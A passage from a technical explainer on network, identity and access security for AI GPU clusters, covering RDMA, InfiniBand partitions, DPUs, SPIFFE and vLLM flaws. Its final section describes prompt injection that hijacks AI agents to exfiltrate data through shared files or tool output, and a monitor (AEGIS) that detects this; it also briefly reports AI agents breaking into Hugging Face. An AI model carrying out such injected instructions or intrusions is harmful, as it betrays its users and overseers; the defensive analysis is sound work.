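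These zones are a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. A later NIST publication by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) gives more specific guidance, adapting 60 of the agency's general security controls to supercomputers.

The GPU fabric is the hardest network to police because it is so fast. If each of the 64 servers in the example has eight fabric ports of 400 gigabits per second, together they can send about 205 terabits per second, roughly 2,000 times the capacity of the external link. A single port could move the 1 TB of weights in 20 seconds. An ordinary firewall could not handle the fabric's combined traffic, so the operator has to enforce the rules in the switches, network cards or servers.

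### Why GPU servers trust one another

When a training job starts on several servers, its processes need each other's network addresses. In PyTorch, one process runs a TCPStore, a small server through which the others exchange addresses and settings before opening connections to share gradients. PyTorch Distributed, the part of the library that handles this communication, has no authorization, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. Any machine that can reach its ports can therefore send messages to the job.

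PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* says that the library's distributed features are for internal communication only. According to vLLM's *Security* page, PyTorch leaves out authorization for performance reasons. Speed is a good reason not to encrypt every gradient in software, because GPUs may have to wait for the exchange. It is a weaker reason to leave out authentication, which could happen once, when a process connects, and would add almost no time to a job that runs for weeks.

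Because PyTorch's developers document the limitation, other organizations may not treat its consequences as flaws. Debian's security tracker lists *CVE-2024-48063*, a report that an attacker could run code through PyTorch's distributed features. Debian's maintainers rated it "unimportant" because PyTorch restricts those features to internal use. Ray's developers defended their open dashboard in the same way. An operator who looks only for urgent entries in lists of known flaws will therefore miss this risk.

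An isolated network helps only if programs listen on that network alone. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) describes a flaw in one of vLLM's methods for moving KV caches between servers. Operators could give the connection a private address with the `--kv-ip` option, but this affected only the client's side. PyTorch's TCPStore, which handles the server's side, listens on all of a server's network interfaces, whatever address it is given. In the example cluster, a serving engine with this setup would also have accepted messages from the front-end network.

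The flaw let an attacker who could reach the port run code on the server, and it received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Few deployments were vulnerable, though, because the flaw affected only versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 running vLLM's older V0 engine with a transfer method named PyNcclPipe. Since version 0.8.5, vLLM has forced the store to listen only on the private interface.

An operator who set the private address and relied on it had an open port without knowing it. To catch such errors, operators can check which addresses a running server listens on and try to connect from each of the other networks. vLLM's developers also recommend a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the API's port and those from trusted servers to the internal ports. Such a firewall would have protected the vulnerable versions from outsiders, but not from an attacker on one of the trusted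 servers.

### A flaw copied between serving engines

For a time, an attacker on a trusted server could take over other servers running any of several popular serving engines. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the flaw to a pattern the company found in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without authenticating the sender. It then unpacked them with pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Unpacking a pickle can run code chosen by whoever made it, so the format is safe only for data from a trusted source.

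Oligo then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max server. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM." An operator who switched engines for safety could have installed the same flaw again.

The projects responded in different ways:

| Project | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
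| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made its newer V1 engine the default in place of the vulnerable V0 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a keyed checksum to authenticate messages |
| Modular's Max server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | By the time of Oligo's report | Made incomplete fixes |
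| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | By the time of Oligo's report | Remained vulnerable |

Replacing pickle is more thorough than adding a keyed checksum, because the receiver no longer unpacks a format that can run code. A keyed checksum proves that the sender has the right key, but an attacker who takes over a server with that key can still send harmful pickles.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025) reports the findings and gives two severity scores for the original flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. A company that patches only flaws above a certain score could have patched this one or left it, depending on which score it used.

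Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. But many other programs use ZeroMQ, so the figure does not show how many vulnerable engines were exposed.

### How direct memory access bypasses a server's firewall

Even a well-configured firewall on a server misses some traffic, such as RDMA. To use RDMA, a program registers a region of memory with the network card, which issues a key for it. The program sends the key and the memory address to a partner on another server, which can then read or write the region directly. Oracle points out that the region can be in GPU memory as well as main memory.

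A server's firewall is normally part of the operating system and inspects packets as they pass through the system's network software. RDMA packets bypass that software, so the firewall's rules do not apply to them. According to NIST, RDMA may also bypass other kernel protections, such as SELinux, which restricts what each program may do.

Kubernetes network policies have the same gap. An operator could forbid all traffic between two tenants and confirm that an ordinary connection fails while the RDMA path remains open, so a proper test has to include RDMA.

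The memory key is often the main remaining protection. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that someone with a valid key and the right address needs no further authentication. If a program registers too large a region or leaks its key, another tenant may be able to read or corrupt its data. The operating system would not detect even a very fast theft, because the individual reads bypass it.

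The same work suggests moving the RDMA software for storage from the host to a DPU. The DPU could issue short-lived keys for small memory regions and give each tenant a separate protection domain, a group of connections and memory regions that may be used only together. Checks are also possible when a program registers memory or opens a connection, because these steps do involve software. *MTRDMA* (2026) proposes isolating tenants at this stage with a lightweight layer outside the kernel.

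### InfiniBand partitions and link encryption

InfiniBand networks can be divided into partitions. A program called the subnet manager configures the switches and network cards, and it can assign each port to one or more partitions. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. The receiving card discards packets whose key does not match an entry in its table, and switches can filter them too.

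Full members of a partition can communicate with every other member, but limited members can communicate only with full members. If an operator made a storage server a full member and the compute servers limited members, the compute servers could all reach the storage server but not one another.

When configured correctly, partitions keep two ports from exchanging ordinary traffic unless the ports share a partition. They do not protect full members of the same partition from each other. Because partitions apply to ports, two containers that use the same port usually share its partitions. A tenant can also slow traffic in other partitions by filling shared links.

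Partitions also depend on the subnet manager, because whoever controls it can rewrite them. InfiniBand uses management keys to stop other machines from changing a port's settings, but a key of zero turns this check off, so the operator must set a nonzero key. The subnet manager is part of the control plane and should run on a machine that tenants cannot log in to.

A partition key is a label and does not hide any data. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA, which can move more than 100 gigabits per second with microsecond delays, has no built-in encryption. InfiniBand also exchanges its keys in plain text, which makes it vulnerable to an attacker between two servers.

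TLS, the encryption used on the web, does not fit RDMA well. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that software on the receiving server would normally decrypt the data, but RDMA bypasses that software. Many RDMA cards therefore encrypt data in hardware on the card, for example with Google's PSP protocol.

If one processor core can encrypt 5 GB per second, a server in the example cluster would need about 80 cores to encrypt in software everything its eight ports can send. Hardware encryption leaves those cores free for the job, but the operator has to buy cards that support it for both ends of a connection.

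*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) describes sRDMA, which uses programmable network cards to authenticate and encrypt each transfer, and Bedrock, which uses programmable switches to check where RDMA traffic comes from and what it may access. Encryption keeps someone who taps a cable or controls a switch from reading the gradients, while access control limits which servers may exchange them. Neither stops an attacker who has taken over a server that has the right keys and permissions.

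### Enforcing network rules with a DPU

A cloud provider that rents out whole servers cannot rely on rules that the servers enforce themselves, because the tenant has full control of the operating system and can change or remove those rules. BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, moves the rules to a data processing unit (DPU).

Suppose the operator wants the training team's servers to exchange gradients with each other but not to reach the serving team's servers. An administrator sends this rule to the DPU in each server through an out-of-band port, which is separate from the networks that tenants use. The provider's software, running on the DPU's own processor, translates the rule into settings for the server's SuperNICs, the network cards that connect the server to the GPU fabric. The DPU writes the settings to each card over a dedicated connection,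 without using the host's processor. If a program on a training server tries to contact a serving server, the card blocks the traffic.

The training team can still use the cards to move data at full speed, but it cannot see or change their settings, even if it replaces the server's operating system. In earlier designs, according to NVIDIA, cloud providers used DPUs to control north-south traffic, but software on the host configured the cards for east-west traffic. A tenant who controlled the host could therefore interfere with the rules for the GPU fabric.

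Astra enforces only the rules the operator has written, so a hijacked training job could still attack the same team's other servers over a permitted path. NVLink traffic also bypasses the network cards. If two tenants share a rack, the operator has to separate them on NVLink by other means.

NVIDIA claims that its security software for DPUs detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches" and enforces rules on network and file access at up to 800 gigabits per second. It does not name the products or the test behind the detection comparison, so a buyer cannot tell how that comparison applies to a particular cluster. The 800-gigabit figure is a maximum, and a buyer could test it with the rules the cluster will use.

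The DPU also becomes a very valuable target. NVIDIA's Argus software runs on the DPU and reads parts of the host's memory directly to detect attacks. SNAP presents remote storage to the host as a local disk, so file requests pass through the DPU. Vault controls which programs may open which files.

An attacker who took over the DPU could turn off the network rules, read or alter files on their way to the host, and send false reports to the security team. The attacker might also read passwords, prompts or weights from the host's memory. NVIDIA says that Argus protects privacy by exporting only operational and security information, but an attacker who controls the DPU could remove this software restriction.

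NVIDIA argues that attackers on the host cannot tamper with the DPU. This argument does not cover someone who breaks into the management network and reaches the DPU through the port that delivers its rules. If one system manages the DPUs in all 64 servers of the example cluster, an attacker who controls it could open the whole GPU fabric with a single change. The operator should therefore protect that system at least as carefully as the BMCs.

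### Containers, virtual machines and whole servers

Network rules between servers do not separate tenants on the same server. An operator can divide a server into containers or virtual machines, or give each tenant whole servers.

| Division | What the tenants share | What could let one tenant reach another | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | The operating system's kernel, drivers and helper programs | A flaw in any of these | Very little |
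| Virtual machines | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and the hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware | Some performance, and a more complicated setup for GPUs and RDMA |
| Whole servers | The networks, and the same hardware at different times | Faulty network rules or poor cleaning between tenants | Unused capacity and time for cleaning |

Containers can fail to protect the host server from malicious code. In 2025, researchers at Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the server's GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container escape to the host (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). Kerravala calls such a flaw a risk to the whole industry because so many AI systems depend on the toolkit.

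The flaw was in the toolkit, not the Linux kernel, so it is only indirect evidence about shared kernels. It does show that helper programs on the host must be secure too. They need high privileges to prepare a container, and a mistake in one of them can expose every other container on the server.

If each tenant had a virtual machine with its own kernel and toolkit, the attacker would have escaped from the container only into their own virtual machine. Reaching another tenant would have required a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware. Containers are still useful within one team, whose members already trust one another with the same data.

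Virtual machines and containers both have to share the server's network cards. According to Friese and colleagues, NVIDIA offers two ways to share InfiniBand cards in Kubernetes. All containers can use one shared RDMA device, or the card can appear as several virtual cards, a feature called SR-IOV. Virtual cards make it easier to give tenants different permissions, but the cards for Slingshot, a fast network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), did not support SR-IOV when Friese and colleagues wrote.

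Giving each tenant whole servers prevents attacks that depend on tenants sharing a machine at the same time. However, the previous tenant may have left data in memory or changed the firmware. NIST recommends measures such as resetting the GPUs, rebooting the server, validating its firmware and checking that critical files have not changed, but acknowledges that this takes time away from jobs. If cleaning takes ten minutes per server, cleaning all 64 servers once uses about 85 hours of GPU time. That is a small loss when a tenant keeps a server for weeks, but a large one if each job lasts a few minutes.

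In the example cluster, it would make sense to give the two teams separate servers, with a DPU or switch enforcing the rules between them. Each team could then use containers for its own jobs. This wastes capacity when only one team is busy, but administrators can clean idle servers and move them to the busy team.

### Bristol's shared supercomputer

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Bristol test of a way to separate containers on a fast network. The team used part of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. They built one environment for research on sensitive data such as medical records and another for running AI models in isolation, partly for users at the UK's AI Security Institute.

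Isambard-AI's Slingshot network divides traffic using numbers called virtual network identifiers (VNIs). The Bristol team adapted a method from Friese and colleagues that gives each job its own VNI. When a job starts, a service reserves a VNI for it, and a plugin then sets which container may use that VNI on the network card. To open an RDMA connection, the container must present the right VNI and permission. The card adds the VNI to every packet, switches forward the packet only within that VNI, and the receiving card checks it again.

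The permission belongs to the container's network namespace, the separate view of the network that Linux gives it. A program in a container may be able to change its user ID, but not its namespace's ID, which the host controls. A program in another container therefore cannot get the same permission just by changing its user ID.

Watson and colleagues tested this in four ways. Containers with the same VNI could communicate on one server and across two servers. When the VNI was changed on one side, communication stopped. A third container given a victim's VNI and permission number still could not open a connection, because it had the wrong namespace. They call this last test preliminary, and it did not cover an attacker who had already escaped from a container.

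Such an attacker could probably defeat the system, because privileged software on each server decides which containers may use which VNIs, and an administrator on the server could change those permissions. BlueField Astra is meant to prevent this by removing the host's control over the settings.

The risk is greater at Bristol because jobs that use Slingshot currently run with broad privileges. They need access to files and devices on the host, so the team relaxed Kubernetes' usual security restrictions for them. Watson and colleagues write that this "undermines the intent of the isolation model" and suggest tighter controls.

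VNI isolation had almost no effect on network speed. A small message took about 2.22 microseconds between servers without Kubernetes and 3.11 microseconds with it, whether or not the isolation was on, so the extra 0.89 microseconds came from running the job in Kubernetes. For large messages, all the setups reached the network's maximum of 200 gigabits per second.

The team also ran the Llama 3.1 405B language model on eight GPUs in two servers. The isolated system took less than half as long per token as either of two standard setups, and it produced about three times as many tokens per second as the one that followed Bristol's own instructions. Isolation cannot explain this improvement. Watson and colleagues write that they had accidentally optimized their setup, so the comparison shows only that an isolated system can be fast.

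Keeping the system running was harder. Each network card has only three units of a certain hardware resource available to users, and every container with a VNI takes one, so at most three such containers can share a card. Finished jobs kept their VNIs until someone deleted the job records, so the supply of VNIs gradually ran out. The team now deletes these records after a set time, which leaves a less complete audit trail. One program that gives containers access to the network cards had not been updated for more than a year, so it seems unlikely to get security fixes.

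### Thomson's three clusters

The makers of Thomson, an AI model from the information company Thomson Reuters, placed more of their boundaries between clusters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a development platform with three:

- The primary cluster contains the control plane, the main copies of models and datasets, and all work that does not need GPUs.
- The evaluation sandbox cluster runs code that AI models write during tests. It has no connection to the internet or to the company's internal systems.
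- The GPU cluster, rented from a specialized provider, runs training and inference. Its servers communicate over InfiniBand.

The team chose this layout partly for security and partly because GPUs are scarce. It moved several times to wherever it could rent enough GPUs in one place. Since the control plane stayed with the main cloud provider, the team could replace the GPU cluster without rebuilding everything else. The separation also keeps the job scheduler and the main copies of the models farther from an attacker who takes over a GPU server.

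The platform copies each model's weights and each dataset to a cache on the GPU cluster before a job reads them, so a thief could take a usable copy without reaching the primary cluster. The company that rents out the GPUs may also be able to access these copies.

Chen and colleagues write that they run untrusted code from models in an environment physically separate from ordinary training. The one exception in their description is some training exercises in which the model writes shell commands that run in containers on the training cluster itself. These containers have no network, cannot access the host's files and can write only to a temporary folder. But they normally share the host's kernel, so a container escape could give the model's code access to a server that is training the model.

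The company serves models from another 11 clusters in four geographic regions. Some authenticate users and route their requests, while others run the models, and no cluster does both. This separation is mainly meant to keep a fault in one cluster from spreading, but it also prevents a flaw in the routing software from directly exposing a machine with weights in its memory.

The two platforms compare with NIST's zones as follows:

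| NIST's zone | Bristol | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A separate access cluster with a proxy, for sensitive research | Routing clusters without GPUs, for serving |
| Management | Kubernetes control plane on the same servers and network as the jobs | Primary cluster, away from the GPU provider |
| High-performance computing | An isolated cluster with a VNI for each job | Rented GPU cluster |
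| Data storage | Encrypted volumes on the servers' own disks | Main copies in the primary cloud, working copies in the GPU cluster |

Bristol departs most from NIST's advice in the management zone. Watson and colleagues attribute several network problems to running the Kubernetes control plane and job traffic on the same servers, and they suggest moving the control plane off the Slingshot network. Thomson already separates control and job traffic, which is possible partly because one company controls all the work, while Bristol has to let organizations with different rules share a national supercomputer.

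NIST places all users' jobs in the high-performance computing zone and has no zone equivalent to Thomson's evaluation sandbox. An operator has good reason to add one if a model writes and runs its own code. In the example cluster, the operator could run the sandbox on a few servers without GPUs and give them no route to the GPU fabric, the checkpoints or the BMCs.

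## Authenticating every service and person on every path

Network rules control which machines may connect, but they do not identify the program or person using a connection. If a firewall lets the gateway's server reach a serving engine, any program on that server can reach the engine too. The programs at both ends therefore need to authenticate each other and identify the person each request is for.

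### One request through the example cluster

Suppose an analyst at one of the serving team's customers asks the model about a scanned contract that the customer keeps in the cluster's storage. The request crosses three connections.

| Connection | What the caller proves | What the receiver proves | What the receiver then checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst to gateway | The analyst's identity, with a token from a login | The gateway's identity, with a certificate | The token is genuine and current |
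| Gateway to the proxy beside the engine | The gateway's workload identity, plus an internal token for the analyst | The engine's workload identity | The gateway may call the chat endpoint, and the token is valid |
| Engine to storage | The engine's workload identity, plus the same internal token | The storage service's workload identity | Engines may read customers' files, and this file belongs to the analyst's company |

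On the first connection, the analyst's software checks the gateway's certificate before sending its token, a signed statement of who the analyst is, so that the token doesn't go to an impostor. The gateway verifies the token and exchanges it for an internal one that names the analyst and the company and lasts a few minutes.

The gateway and the engine's proxy use mutual TLS. The engine has to prove its identity too, because the gateway is about to send it a customer's text.

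The storage service checks both the engine's identity and the analyst's token. If it checked only the engine's identity, an attacker who took over the engine could request every customer's files. With both checks, the attacker can request only the files of customers whose tokens pass through that engine. The operator has to make sure the token travels with the request all the way to storage.

When the engine starts and loads the 1 TB of weights, there is no user and no token. The storage service can check only the engine's own identity, so a program that fraudulently obtained that identity could copy the model.

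### How a program gets an identity

Passwords and API keys in a program's settings can leak, and someone has to distribute and replace them. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that gives programs identities without stored secrets. SPIRE is its reference implementation. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a different identity system for AI agents, names Uber, Stripe and Netflix as production users of SPIFFE.

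A serving engine might have the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://cluster.example/serving/engine`. The first part, `cluster.example`, is the trust domain, a group of programs whose identity documents share the same root keys. The rest identifies the program. An administrator registers this ID with the SPIRE server and lists the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

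1. A helper program, the SPIRE agent (which has nothing to do with AI agents), starts on each server and sends the SPIRE server evidence of which machine it is on. On a rented virtual server, this may be an identity document from the cloud provider. On the company's own hardware, it may be proof that the machine holds a private key in a security chip.
2. The SPIRE server verifies the evidence and gives the SPIRE agent its own identity. It then sends the agent the registrations that apply to that machine, but no others.
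3. The SPIRE agent obtains a certificate for each registered program and stores it.
4. The serving engine starts and requests its identity over a local connection, without a password. The SPIRE agent finds out from the operating system which process is calling, and from Kubernetes which service account it runs under.
5. The SPIRE agent compares these facts with the registrations and gives the engine the matching certificate and private key.

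The certificates last one hour by default, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, and a thief cannot use a stolen key after its certificate expires. SPIRE renews the certificates automatically. If each of the example cluster's 64 servers ran ten registered programs, SPIRE would issue at least 640 certificates an hour, or about one every six seconds, which a server can easily handle but would be impossible by hand. Because the certificates expire so soon, programs start to lose their identities if SPIRE stops working for an hour, so the operator needs a plan for its failure.

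When the gateway connects to the engine's proxy, each side sends its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key, without revealing the key. Each then verifies the other's certificate against the trust domain's root certificates and reads the SPIFFE ID in it. The proxy can then apply a rule that only the gateway may call the chat endpoint.

A program can also prove its SPIFFE identity with a token. SPIFFE's developers recommend certificates whenever possible, because an attacker who copies a token in transit can use it to impersonate the program. A token may be the only option when a proxy that reads HTTP requests sits between two programs, since a mutual TLS connection ends at the proxy.

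SPIRE's checks are only as precise as the conditions in its registrations. If the only condition for the engine's identity is a Kubernetes service account, anyone who can start a container under that account can obtain the identity and read the weights. Anyone who can change the registrations can give the engine's identity to another program, so the SPIRE server belongs on the management network.

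SPIFFE also assumes that programs on the same server cannot steal each other's credentials, and it leaves that isolation to the operator. An attacker who escapes from a container and takes over the host could probably impersonate every program registered there. But each machine receives only its own registrations, so a training server would not hold the serving engine's identity if the two teams used separate servers. The evidence in the first step identifies a machine but does not necessarily show that its firmware and software are intact.

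SPIFFE handles only authentication, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out. The storage service still needs its own rules on what each identity may do.

### NIST's rules for cloud services

Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, turn the general principles of Rose and colleagues into rules for applications that consist of many small services. Their guide, NIST SP 800-207A, has five requirements for identity:

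- Services encrypt every connection between them, wherever they run.
- Each service proves its identity with a short-lived credential.
- Rules based on these identities determine which service may call which.
- Each service on the path verifies a token that represents the user.
- The system checks that this user may act on the particular resource.

The example request meets all five. It also includes two compromises that Chandramouli and Butcher accept for speed. Ideally, services would authenticate each other on every request, but this would slow responses too much, so they authenticate once per connection and keep connections short, sometimes only 15 to 30 minutes. If an attacker takes over the gateway and the operator revokes the gateway's identity, open connections may keep working for that long unless the operator also closes them.

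The second compromise concerns the user, who cannot log in again at every hop, so the gateway exchanges the analyst's token for an internal one that each service can verify by itself. Chandramouli and Butcher stress that a service must check the token's signature as well as read its contents. Otherwise, it would accept a token that an attacker had written.

The guide also sets three conditions for policy enforcement points: every request must pass through them, they must be verifiable, and they must be independent of the application's code. A small proxy beside each service can meet these conditions. vLLM's API key check fails at least two, because it is part of vLLM and covers only some paths.

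These proxies can enforce finer rules than a firewall. A firewall might let the training servers connect to the model registry on port 443. A rule based on identities could let the training program read one list in the registry but not change anything. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend using both kinds of rules, partly because some regulations still require network rules. If a company does not know which of its services call each other, they suggest recording the actual requests and writing rules from that record. Somebody has to review those rules because the record could include an intruder's connections.

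Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells software for managing such proxies, but operators can also use open-source ones such as Envoy. A bigger limitation for an AI cluster is that RDMA transfers bypass these proxies. The guide's rules therefore work for prompts, registries and administrative calls, but operators still need partitions and rules in the network cards to protect gradients.

### Separate identities for the user, the application and its tools

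Suppose the training team has an AI agent that uses one powerful credential to search job logs, submit jobs and delete old checkpoints. A new colleague who is only allowed to read logs could ask the agent to delete a checkpoint, and the storage service would accept the agent's credential and delete it. The log would show only that the agent deleted the checkpoint, so investigators could not tell who had asked for the deletion, or whether anyone had. If the operator then revoked the credential, the agent would stop working for the whole team.

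With separate identities, the storage service can identify that the request comes from the agent on behalf of the new colleague, and refuse it. Red Hat recommends that the application running the agent check permission before it calls a tool, and that the tool check again. The second check still works if an attacker bypasses the application or the application's rules are out of date.

For users, Red Hat recommends OAuth 2.1, a standard for delegating access. An OAuth token can be limited to particular actions, a short period, one receiving service and one user. A token limited to searching logs could not be used to delete checkpoints. Red Hat also advises giving each request an identifier that links the model's output, the proposed tool call and the action that followed, so investigators can reconstruct the sequence.

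An ordinary API key has none of these limits unless the service adds them, and it works for whoever holds it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for Anthropic's models. They used it outside their assigned work to access models including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get any model weights.

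No finished standard yet covers the whole chain from a person to an agent to its tools. *AIP* describes four drafts on agent identity that appeared in early 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The authorization section of one draft read "TODO Security." Another draft ties an agent's identity to its owner's but does not cover agents that pass work to other agents.

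NIST is at an early stage too. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on identifying and authorizing AI agents. Its aims include tracing each action to the agent's own identity and to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

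SPIFFE can give an AI agent a workload identity, but *AIP* argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. This objection applies mainly when every new agent needs its own registration, because SPIRE prepares certificates in advance for registered programs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) raises the more basic problem that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the machines that programs run on, and agents may work across several companies. The operator does have that control within a single cluster.

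### The same check on every route

Consistent authentication means that every route to a function requires the same proof of identity, checked in the same way. Different functions can have different requirements. For example, replacing the weights may require stronger proof than sending a prompt. But if a prompt needs a key at one address, it should need one at every address that accepts prompts. vLLM breaks this rule by design, because its key covers only some of the paths that generate text. In 2026, the key turned out not to reliably protect the paths it was meant to cover.

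The flaw, CVE-2026-48746, let anyone who could reach a vLLM server use the protected endpoints without the API key. OSV's *vLLM* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0 as affected. *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10.

The security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing source code. CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) reproduces the vLLM developers' explanation that vLLM determined each request's path twice. The authentication check read the path from a web address that Starlette, vLLM's web framework, had reconstructed partly from other information in the request. The router, which sends each request to the code for its endpoint, used the path the client had requested. An attacker could make the two paths differ, so that the check read a path that needed no key while the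 router sent the request to an endpoint that required one.

In version 0.22.0, the check reads the path directly from the request, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-48746*. Other programs that rely on Starlette's reconstructed address for security can have the same problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) advises users of those programs to upgrade to Starlette 1.0.1 or later, which validates the information before using it. The security company Corgea reports in *CVE-2026-48710* that CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws on September 2, 2026.

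The severity score assumes that an attacker could read confidential data and disrupt the service, but not alter anything. That may be too optimistic for some servers. If an operator had enabled the endpoint for loading adapters, which the same key protects, an attacker might also have been able to change the model's behavior.

Servers behind a web server that follows the HTTP standard, such as Nginx, were not affected, unless an attacker inside the cluster could bypass it and connect directly to the engine.

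When an authentication check is separate from the routing, it has to predict where a request will go, and an attacker can exploit any wrong prediction. It is safer to let the router choose the endpoint first and then apply that endpoint's requirements. The server should also require credentials for everything except a short list of public endpoints, whereas vLLM required its key only for certain paths. Requiring the key by default would have made the attack harder, but perhaps not impossible, because an attacker could have tried to disguise a request as one for a public path.

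A proxy with an allowlist can have the same weakness, because the proxy and the engine each parse the path separately. The proxy should reject malformed requests and forward the path exactly as it checked it. Mutual TLS adds a second barrier because it authenticates the connection before either program parses a path. It would have prevented an outsider without a certificate from sending the malicious request, but not an attacker who had taken over the gateway.

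### People with access to weights and controls

A stolen employee account can be more dangerous than a stolen customer token, because some employees can copy the weights or change the rules. Anthropic's 2023 *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Employees who need access would give a business reason and ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time.

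OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company applied similar ideas. OpenAI has since changed its research environment, so the description is mainly of historical interest. The company built a service, AccessManager, that sent each access request to the people authorized to approve it. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles so that employees would not request broader ones than they needed, and people reviewed the suggestions.

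Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that any employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. The key protects against fake login pages because it works only with the real site. Requiring a second person's approval makes a single stolen account harder to misuse, and the time limit keeps old permissions from accumulating.

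Anthropic disclosed further controls in its February 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It now makes privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour and lets only approved company devices log in to systems that hold weights. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. This network check is compatible with zero trust because it adds to the other requirements rather than replacing them.

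OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The company reports that it has reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and strengthened the boundaries between systems. The paper gives no new details on how employees get access to weights.

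These descriptions come from the companies themselves and do not include figures on how often approvers refuse a request. Approval adds little protection if a busy colleague grants every request without reading it. In its 2025 and 2026 reports, Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it says it has covered. It defines them as people who have permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which includes an employee who can request access and deceive the colleague who approves it.

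An employee who can change the serving engine's code could also get around approval rules for people. The engine reads the weights without approval every time it starts, so the employee could make it copy them elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both require additional reviewers for certain code changes. In the example cluster, two people should approve any manual copying of weights and any change to the engine's code, its SPIRE registration or the proxies' rules.

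### Agents that attackers hijack after they log in

An attacker who hijacks an AI agent by prompt injection can pass every check described so far, because the agent's certificate, the user's token and the permissions are all still valid.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) studies this problem on supercomputers, where an agent normally has all its user's permissions across all the user's projects. The agent can also send data out in its encrypted messages to the company that runs its language model, and the operator has to leave that connection open. The paper considers four attacks. In three, the attacker hides instructions in shared data files, in a temporary folder that several jobs on a server use, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent leaves data in a shared place and another sends it out.

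The AEGIS defense checks what an agent does as well as who it is. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send and how long it may run. A person can write the profile from scratch or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

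On each server, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts a program. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for one agent reading a file that another has just written. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

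Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one 256-core server, where it detected each of the four attacks in all three trials. Detection took about half a second because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting period. With reports every 100 milliseconds, it took about 50 milliseconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time with one-second reports and 0.44% with the faster ones. The monitor added more overhead. Test programs that only opened or read files took 24% to 28% longer, although the estimated overhead for more realistic workloads was between 0.3% and 4%.

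AEGIS detected the attacks after only 50 to 519 bytes had left the system, but the attacks were trying to steal only about that much. Almost the same amounts left in a separate simulation in which all four attacks succeeded in sending out their data, so AEGIS seems to have detected the thefts after most or all of the data had gone. A password fits in 50 bytes, so AEGIS might be too late to protect one. It could still interrupt the theft of a model, because in half a second a thief could send only 6.25 GB over the example cluster's external link, or about 0.6% of the weights.

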